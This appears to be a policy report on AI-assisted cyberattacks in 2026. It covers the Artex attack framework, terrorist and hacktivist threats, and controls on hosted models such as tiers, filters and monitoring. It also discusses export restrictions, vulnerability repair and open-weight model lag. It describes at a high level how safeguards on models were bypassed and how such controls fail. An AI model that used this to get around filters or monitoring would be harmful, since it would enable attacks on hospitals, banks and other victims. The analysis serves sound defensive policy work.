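In July 2026 a developer published Artex, free software similar to what the spies described by Anthropic had built for themselves. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer was a Chinese security engineer, who said he had meant it for authorised security testing and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. He withdrew it in October, but by then other people had copied it and a commercial version was on sale.

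Artex is what security specialists call a framework or harness, software to which the user connects a separate AI model. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and agents then choose and run the attack tools. The most common models in attackers' copies of Artex were cheap Chinese ones from DeepSeek, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November.

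The FBI said in that alert that various attackers had used Artex since August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others around the world. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers seeking money stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The FBI also said that Artex lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run several complex operations at once. This is the most direct official support for the fear that novices will become dangerous, but the FBI does not say how many such novices there are.

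The alert also says that researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet, but this figure counts installations rather than attacks and may include legitimate testers. The FBI also writes that an attack on customers of a cloud backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts further down the chain. A reprint of the alert six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. Since those attempts may have failed, the figure cannot serve as a count of victims.

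The most striking figure comes from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com reported in November. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator counts all reports, whatever tools the attacker used. One break-in at a shared supplier can also produce a report from each of its customers, and publicity about attacks leads more firms to check their systems. Even so, an increase this large is hard to explain by better reporting alone.

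Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though it gave no figure. It said the effects ranged from outages to the compromise of whole systems. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that Artex was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

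Three weeks before the NCSC's statement, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in vulnerabilities that software makers were finding and fixing. Both this and the NCSC's observation can be true, because attackers with agents were mostly using old, neglected weaknesses, so their attacks could multiply without much use of the newly found flaws. Some of the rise may also come from established attackers who have swapped their older tools for AI, which would make AI-assisted attacks increase faster than attacks as a whole.

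The FBI also warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau named no victims or groups and announced no arrests. In the same week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Together, the agencies confirmed that the attacks are real and widespread, but they did not establish how many came from criminals.

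Reports can also overstate how independently the agents work. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls the AI "autonomous", while the FBI describes the attacks as "largely automated". A person still sets the objective for Artex. This hardly matters to a victim, but it means the police can still look for someone who picked the target and expects the money.

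### Packaged skill

According to Martin, Britain's NCSC says that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The NCSC still credits the frameworks with an "uplift in capability". Compared with people working without them, they are faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale. The two statements are consistent if uplift includes carrying out familiar attacks more often and at lower cost.

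The NCSC also says basic security measures would prevent nearly everything it has seen. That is less reassuring for a small firm with no security staff than for a well-run bank. Koch argues that AI agents make it worthwhile to attack companies that once seemed too small. He cites a European survey of small and medium-sized firms in which 57% said a serious cyber incident would probably put them out of business.

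Murray and colleagues' risk model assumes that outside limits would hold down the number of attempts each attacker makes. The autumn evidence suggests that those limits have loosened, because the NCSC describes inexpensive attacks that can run without a break. But nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether each attacker is making more attempts or there are more attackers.

Koch expects most criminals to use AI-enhanced services that write phishing kits, adapt published exploits and advise on what to do after a break-in, without ever learning to find new vulnerabilities themselves. He calls this "capability packaging". In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC similarly expected most groups below the top tier to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. Criminals already rent ransomware and buy access to networks, so buying an AI agent would fit how they work.

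The thesis has held up well, except on timing. Koch predicted that packaged agents for multi-step attacks were 18 to 36 months away, but Artex appeared in July of the same year and had a commercial version by November. The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers of model access, another part of the packaging trade. However, Artex began as a free download, so some criminals may not need to buy much.

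If packaged tools are the main route, the number of elite hackers is a poor guide to the danger, because one capable developer can equip thousands of users who understand little of what the software does. Those users' attacks also share the software's faults. Current frameworks set off many alarms, though the NCSC warns that later ones may set off fewer. This also skews the statistics, because defenders catch and count the clumsy attacks first.

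The packages do not solve every problem a criminal faces. The August 2025 case suggests that models can help with extortion, but there is much less evidence that they help with laundering the proceeds, which requires accounts, accomplices and trust.

### Terrorists: intent, skill and opportunity

None of the AI-assisted attacks above is known to be the work of terrorists. Whether that lasts depends on whether terrorist groups want to attack through computers, have the skill to do it, and can reach a system where an attack would do serious harm. AI mainly affects the skill. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their basic goals.

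Nobody has publicly shown that a terrorist group has ever killed anyone or destroyed anything substantial with a cyberattack. The table compares attacks that had physical effects with what Islamic State supporters achieved or claimed.

| Incident | Who did it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Central Command's social media accounts, 2015 | Islamic State supporters calling themselves the CyberCaliphate | Propaganda under the military's name |
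| A US retailer's customer records, 2015 | A hacker from Kosovo, who passed the data to Islamic State | Personal details of about 1,300 US military and government staff, published as a threat |
| French broadcaster TV5Monde, 2015 | The "CyberCaliphate" claimed it; Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence | Channels off the air for hours |
| Maroochy sewage system, Australia, 2000 | A former contractor who had worked on the system | Raw sewage in parks and rivers |
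| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | Russian state hackers, according to Western governments | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours |
| Aliquippa water authority, United States, 2023 | A self-described hacktivist group that Washington ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards | One station on manual control; the water supply continued |
| Dam at Bremanger, Norway, 2025 | Pro-Russian hackers, according to Norway's security service | A valve open for about four hours; no reported damage |

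Islamic State wanted to use cyberattacks to frighten people, and its supporters stole data and hijacked accounts. The cyberattacks that had physical effects came from states, people tied to states, and an insider. Hamas and Hezbollah have run more skilled operations than Islamic State, but mainly to spy, and both have had state support. The public record is incomplete because intelligence services do not announce every plot they stop.

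Official reports on terrorists' use of AI have mostly been about propaganda. Europol's 2025 report on terrorism described generative AI chiefly as a way for extremists to produce and spread their material. UN monitors of Islamic State and al-Qaida gave a similar account in 2025. Terrorist groups use AI for propaganda first partly because it is easy, so they may also be interested in other uses.

#### Why industrial systems are harder

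Most of the feared scenarios involve industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves, turbines and switches. Skill with software may get an attacker into such a system, but to cause lasting damage the attacker also has to understand the physical process, know which changes would be dangerous, and anticipate how safety equipment and staff will react. Plants that make the same product may be wired quite differently. The man who attacked the Maroochy sewage system already knew it, and the hackers who cut power in Ukraine first spent months inside the power companies' networks.

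The age of these systems both helps and hinders attackers. Known flaws stay open for years, and *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and critical infrastructure, adds that operators get few chances to test changes. But staff who look after old equipment are often used to running it by hand, as they did at Aliquippa. The incident at Bremanger shows that an intruder can move a valve without causing a disaster.

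The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in a 2026 speech that hostile states were behind three-quarters of cyberattacks on the country's critical infrastructure over the past year, Computer Weekly reported. Criminals, hacktivists, terrorists and everyone else therefore accounted for at most a quarter. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that he also said in the speech that attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in older technology at scale by 2028.

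#### Why a group may prefer violence

A terrorist group also has to weigh a cyberattack against an attack with a knife, vehicle or bomb, which needs less preparation and produces deaths, pictures and an obvious culprit. A computer failure may not look like an attack. In the autumn of 2026, outages disrupted Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies, and Skinner writes that officials blamed most of them on technical problems. A group that secretly caused such an outage would struggle to prove it, although a group that had done nothing could try to claim responsibility.

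Individual attackers have already used AI to help prepare physical attacks. Police said the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. US authorities said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in California that May had also consulted an AI chat program. Both men were preparing a familiar kind of attack, and neither is reported to have considered a cyberattack.

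#### The case that models change this

All of this experience comes from a time when hacking was hard. Groups may have neglected cyberattacks because they lacked skilled people. If so, a model that supplies the skill would bring in attackers who were willing all along. The newest tests give this argument some support. For instance, a newer version of Mythos Preview has succeeded against AISI's simulated industrial control system. A model can also read the manuals and engineering drawings it finds inside a network, which makes up for some of the knowledge its user lacks.

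How much AI models' help to attackers matters depends on how many people want to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 groups and individuals want to do serious damage with cyberattacks, that 1% have the skill, and that 2% can reach a suitable target. If skill and access are unrelated, the expected number of capable attackers is 500 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.1. If models gave half of the 500 the skill, the expected number would be 5. But if only 10 wanted to attack, it would be 0.1 even with the models' help. The people most and least worried about this risk often agree about the models but disagree about how many people want to attack.

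Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply a similar risk formula to catastrophic terrorism. They judge it "likely or probable" (55 to 75% on the British government's scale) that AI help with planning will raise both attempts and successes. They consider greater severity only a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50%), because AI does not remove the physical obstacles to carrying out an attack. These estimates cover terrorism in general, not cyberattacks specifically, and assume that the groups will obtain capable models. The percentages express confidence that each factor will rise, not how much it will rise.

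Kempkey and colleagues also show how quickly an armed group can adopt a technology. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 107 the following year. They carried out 233 in 2022, then 260 in only the first six months of 2023. The cartels have money and territory, and drones produce the visible violence they already wanted. Their use of drones suggests that such groups are not too conservative to change, but it does not show that they would choose a weapon whose effects are slow and uncertain.

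### Hacktivists and state proxies

Many attacks are hard to classify as crime, terrorism or state action. Hacktivists, who attack computers for a political cause, often knock websites offline, and some work closely with governments. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes one such group, the IT Army of Ukraine. A Ukrainian minister publicly called for volunteers to join it two days after Russia's invasion in 2022, and its channel on the messaging app Telegram gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Volunteers attacked the Russian targets posted there, including banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services. The group also had an in-house team, which probably had links to Ukrainian defence and intelligence. Pro-Russian groups such as KillNet and NoName057(16) have attacked Ukrainian and Western targets.

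Hacktivists are more likely than Islamic State to move on to destructive cyberattacks. They already want to attack through computers, they have many willing volunteers, and a state may protect them from arrest or give them intelligence about targets. Most volunteers have lacked skill, which a packaged AI agent provides. The attacks at Aliquippa and Bremanger suggest that hacktivists will tamper with water systems when they can.

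AI also makes it harder to tell these attackers apart. Greig reports that criminals and states both use Artex, so finding it on a network does little to identify the attacker. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malicious software for each operation, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. A related problem arises in the law of war, under which civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Saito and colleagues write that the usual legal test does not count a volunteer as taking a direct part if the volunteer only gives an autonomous system a goal and the system chooses every later step.

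In the first days after an attack, American or Chinese investigators may be unable to tell whether the gang responsible robs both countries or is one that the other government tolerates. This seriously complicates the argument that Washington and Beijing share an enemy.

### Evidence of a real change

The most convincing evidence that criminals have gained from AI would be a sustained rise in losses, measured without guessing AI's role in each attack. Ransom payments, insurance claims or the number of victims named on gangs' websites would need to stay well above the earlier trend for several quarters. If attempts multiplied but payments stayed flat, defences or a shortage of money launderers would be stopping most of the extra attempts from producing payments. Arrest records could show whether newcomers matter, but the police would need to find people with no earlier skill or criminal contacts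 who had used an AI agent to carry out an extortion from break-in to payment.

Attacks would change in kind if criminal groups repeatedly found their own zero-day vulnerabilities and used them against companies that had installed every patch. The NCSC's account of the autumn attacks describes nothing like that. If it did happen, basic security would no longer prevent nearly all attacks, as current advice says it does.

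The clearest sign that terrorists had gained from AI would be an attack in which a group without state support disabled an industrial system for days, or hurt people through it, and records showed that a model had supplied the engineering knowledge. A claim of responsibility or a defaced website would prove little. Earlier signs might include seized computers holding plant documents and records of long sessions with an AI agent, or new efforts to recruit engineers. Much of this evidence becomes public only at trial, often years after the attack, so governments will probably have to choose their controls before they see it.

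## Limiting who can use hosted models, and repairing software first

A company can restrict its own model immediately, and a government can restrict the companies under its jurisdiction. Neither needs an agreement with anyone else. In Mundie's plan, these restrictions give defenders time to repair software. The plan's success therefore depends on how long the restrictions keep criminals from using capable models and how many flaws defenders repair in that time.

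### How companies control access

The simplest control is to ask customers who they are. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three tiers of access that the company opened to security professionals on 6 October 2026. Applicants who qualify have fewer of their requests blocked. Identity checks deter casual offenders and give the police a name to investigate. They fail when a criminal uses somebody else's identity or buys access from a customer who has passed the check. Britain's NCSC has reported that some of the autumn's attackers used illegally resold access. Tiers also make approved accounts more valuable, because a disloyal employee at an approved firm can use a model with few safeguards.

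Everyone else's requests go through filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how these work on Fable 5, a model the company released to the public in June. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check each exchange and block anything that looks like help with an attack, and a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them is more likely to reach harmless material than dangerous material.

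This margin burdens honest users. Suppose customers make a million security-related requests a day and 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that stops 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others would stop 990 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones. Strict filters are therefore hard to sustain without tiers of access, because defenders need a way to keep working.

Monitoring can show everything an account has done, which a filter cannot. It requires records, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days has caused the company real problems with customers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company has since introduced a system that monitors business customers automatically without retaining their data.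 Monitoring can lead to a ban, but usually after some of the harm is done. The extortionist of August 2025 had already reached at least 17 victims, and a banned customer can move to another company's model.

These controls all fail if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the copy without filters or monitoring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. The number of repairs reflects effort but doesn't measure how many weaknesses remain.

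### Mythos, Fable and the export order

Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Glasswing gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic expected other developers to match the model soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

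The choice of partners left large gaps. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect banks and power plants, had no access, although some other agencies did. The Next Web reported that no European government had access either. The White House spent weeks blocking a plan to admit about 70 more organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic said it would add 150 organisations in about 15 countries. CPO Magazine reported that they included ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

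On 9 June Anthropic released a new model under two names. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals unless it obtained a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

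Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. The public account of its reasons therefore comes largely from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same.

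If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help. Anthropic was defending its own product, though, and an official might reasonably have feared that one way past the filters would lead to others. The two sides also had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft one. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to do to use it, and how easily other people could learn it.

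The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). All were American, but the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

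By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to that technique, and the filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

The order relied on a new reading of export law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. If courts agreed, the government would need a new law before it could repeat the order.

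Washington has also taken a gentler approach, using an executive order of 2 June to ask companies to voluntarily submit new models for up to 30 days of testing before general release. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to give its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first. Such voluntary delays give defenders a short head start without cutting off anyone who already relies on a model.

### What restriction by nationality achieved

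Nationality is a poor guide to who will commit a crime. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, an American extortionist could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security staff lost access. Nationality is a more sensible test for foreign spies, and part of the order's legal basis concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including allies.

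Defenders were the clearest losers from the order. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that it cut off even parts of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, though the agency may have kept access to earlier versions. The European Union lost its access days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Within a week, more than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, according to German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

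Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* found that American security firms still had access but a European agency did not. Anthropic was apparently deciding case by case, without public criteria.

The shutdown took Fable 5 away from anyone who was misusing it, but attackers probably lost little because they could still use GPT-5.5. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, exaggerated when he told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that badly needed to test their own systems.

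The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but its effect on allies may last longer. A foreign power company that builds its defences around a hosted American model now knows that Washington can cut off access overnight, so it may prefer a Chinese model that it can download and keep. Chatham House argues that cutting off allies also weakens the cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis.

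A better rule is to approve organisations by their role instead of individual users by their nationality. Lutnick's letter of 26 June did this when it approved organisations and let their foreign employees work. Governments could extend the list of approved organisations to hospitals, banks and power companies in allied countries. But a list would still favour large, well-connected institutions, and small firms and volunteer programmers may need the tools just as much.

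### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

The case for giving defenders early access is that attackers can't use a flaw once it has been repaired. Mythos Preview soon found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the problem. The developers who maintain the two programs have repaired both flaws. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

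Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. This effort is separate from the partners' work on their own products.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
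| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. The outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the findings, and they confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic also had not yet found time to report many confirmed flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the company found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. By those figures, about 4% of the reported flaws have been fixed, compared with 12% by Anthropic's figures.

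Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the numbers differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. The public figures therefore cover only the open-source work and cannot show whether Glasswing as a whole succeeded.

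Even on Anthropic's figures, the backlog of unrepaired flaws is growing. A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quotes the count for 22 May, when maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. The repaired share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair has risen from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of the reports are recent, so repairs for some of these flaws may be in progress.

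Maintainers, many of them volunteers, do much of the sorting of vulnerability reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free scans for projects that want them, and the results can reach maintainers before any person has checked them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from this service, judged six to be minor and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers put the figure at 51.3%. These projects need people to check reports, write repairs and test them, and another model that finds flaws would not help them much.

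### Which flaws attackers use

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported that month. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI and says that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that share, the number of exploited flaws would still have roughly doubled from 2025, to about 1,400.

Defenders cannot ignore the other 98.6%, because nobody knows which flaws attackers will choose. But an operator who can interrupt a power station only twice a year should first repair the flaws that attackers are already using.

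Attackers have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare these flaws with similar ones that went unrepaired for longer.

### The race after discovery

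Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details after a fixed period. The delay gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw, but it protects users only while nobody else finds it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would cut its period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027, and to 45 for others, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. VulnCheck's figures also suggest that duplicate discoveries are increasing. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, though such a sudden jump may partly reflect a change in record-keeping.

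Suppose somebody else has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw each month. The flaw then has an 86% chance of staying private for three months. If the monthly chance of discovery is 30%, the flaw has a 34% chance of staying private for three months and a 70% chance of staying private for one. A shorter deadline helps if it makes maintainers finish the repair sooner. If they cannot, publication reveals an unpatched flaw to every attacker. Anthropic therefore plans to agree on longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as that running critical infrastructure.

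The most public example of this race came in October 2026 and involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers using models from OpenAI and Google had found two critical flaws in it, and PHP's maintainers issued emergency repairs on 21 October, The Next Web reported. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website operators could install the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to a TechTarget article in December.

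SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. The break-ins showed that working exploits existed within five days of the repair, but not how many real sites were still open to attack or whether quick repairs had prevented something worse. The precautions also cut readers off from sites that nobody had broken into.

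### What another great power could add

Repairing software requires the least help from Beijing, because the benefits cross borders anyway. Once PHP's maintainers publish a repair, Chinese websites can install it as soon as American ones can. China could still contribute if its researchers reported more of the flaws they find in software that both countries use. But both governments have a reason to keep some flaws secret, because agencies that break into foreign networks benefit when flaws stay unrepaired. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries.

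Each country can also guard its own model weights. Neither would want to show the other how, since the other is among the most likely to try to steal them. But each has an interest in the other's weights being secure, because a gang that stole a Chinese company's best model could use it to attack an American hospital.

Talks between the United States and China would help more with account bans. If an illegal reseller works from China, an American company can close the accounts it finds, but only Chinese authorities can arrest the reseller. Even limited warnings about resellers could help both countries. Exchanging lists of banned customers would be riskier, because the lists could expose political dissidents or honest security researchers to a foreign government.

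Identity checks and filters would benefit most from matching rules, which would make it harder for criminals to switch to the other country's models. The two governments could agree on which requests require an identity check without sharing customers' names or how their filters work. They could also rate the severity of bypasses on a common scale without revealing how any bypass works. These rules would cover only hosted models, but attackers using Artex most often chose DeepSeek's open-weight models.

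## Models that anyone can download

The filters, monitoring and bans used on hosted models don't work once a model's weights are public, because nobody controls access to it. Anyone with the weights can often also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Some open-weight models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

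A country that restricts its own hosted models therefore still depends on what developers elsewhere publish. For the United States, those developers are mostly Chinese, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. In December 2026 the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind it. Gangs anywhere can download these models and could use them to attack hospitals and banks in China too.

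### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model before the weights came out and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a selection of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

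One of these was ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's set of 41 browser flaws, in which models earn credit for each milestone on the way to a complete exploit. At the last milestone, an attacker can run any code on the target. The other was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June, and with the leading American models. The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The finding that GLM-5.2 produced no complete exploits comes from The Decoder.

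| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Complete exploits, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The gap was widest on complete exploits. An attacker who lacks the skill to finish an exploit gains little from a model that almost completes one. The gap was narrower on the simulated network, which Kimi K3 took over completely in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. But a low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on this network with GLM-5.2 cost $46. If Kimi K3 cost the same and succeeded one time in ten, each takeover would cost about $460 on average.

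UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to compare full abilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. The table therefore overstates the advantage a criminal would gain by choosing an American service over Kimi K3.

Moonshot then published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed. A month before the assessment, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos. Kimi K3's failure to complete a single exploit suggests that this argument was slightly premature. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which by the company's own figures scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims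 GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws.

Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, tested GLM-5.3 after its release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model could build complete exploits by itself and that its safeguards failed in 64 to 100% of simulated misuse attempts. The researchers conclude that the model significantly increases what malicious attackers can do, while also helping defenders.

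### How long the lag is

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones range from about two to seven months, partly because researchers measure different things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of ability and measures the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached a new open-weight model's score. Epoch AI has its own general index and a separate index of cyber ability, which *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses. AISI uses its own cyber tests and updated its July estimate in December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

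| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days on 3 December |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
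| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | New simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release to the open weights |

Kimi K3 lagged further behind in cyber ability than in general ability. At its release it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but it scored less than half as much as the leading American models at writing exploits. American companies had made an unusually large jump in cyber ability that spring. The Decoder also suggests that Chinese models may keep up better in other areas because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

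The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a day each day between releases, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 though the model itself did not change. Barry's estimate dates from before that model came out, so it describes the end of one such period, when the lag is longest.

Raschka also starts counting only when a proprietary model becomes publicly available. Mythos Preview was never released to the public, but the defenders who received it could start repairing software immediately. To measure how long defenders have to prepare, the count should start when they get the model. Raschka's figures are therefore too low for this purpose, even before allowing for the difference between general and cyber ability.

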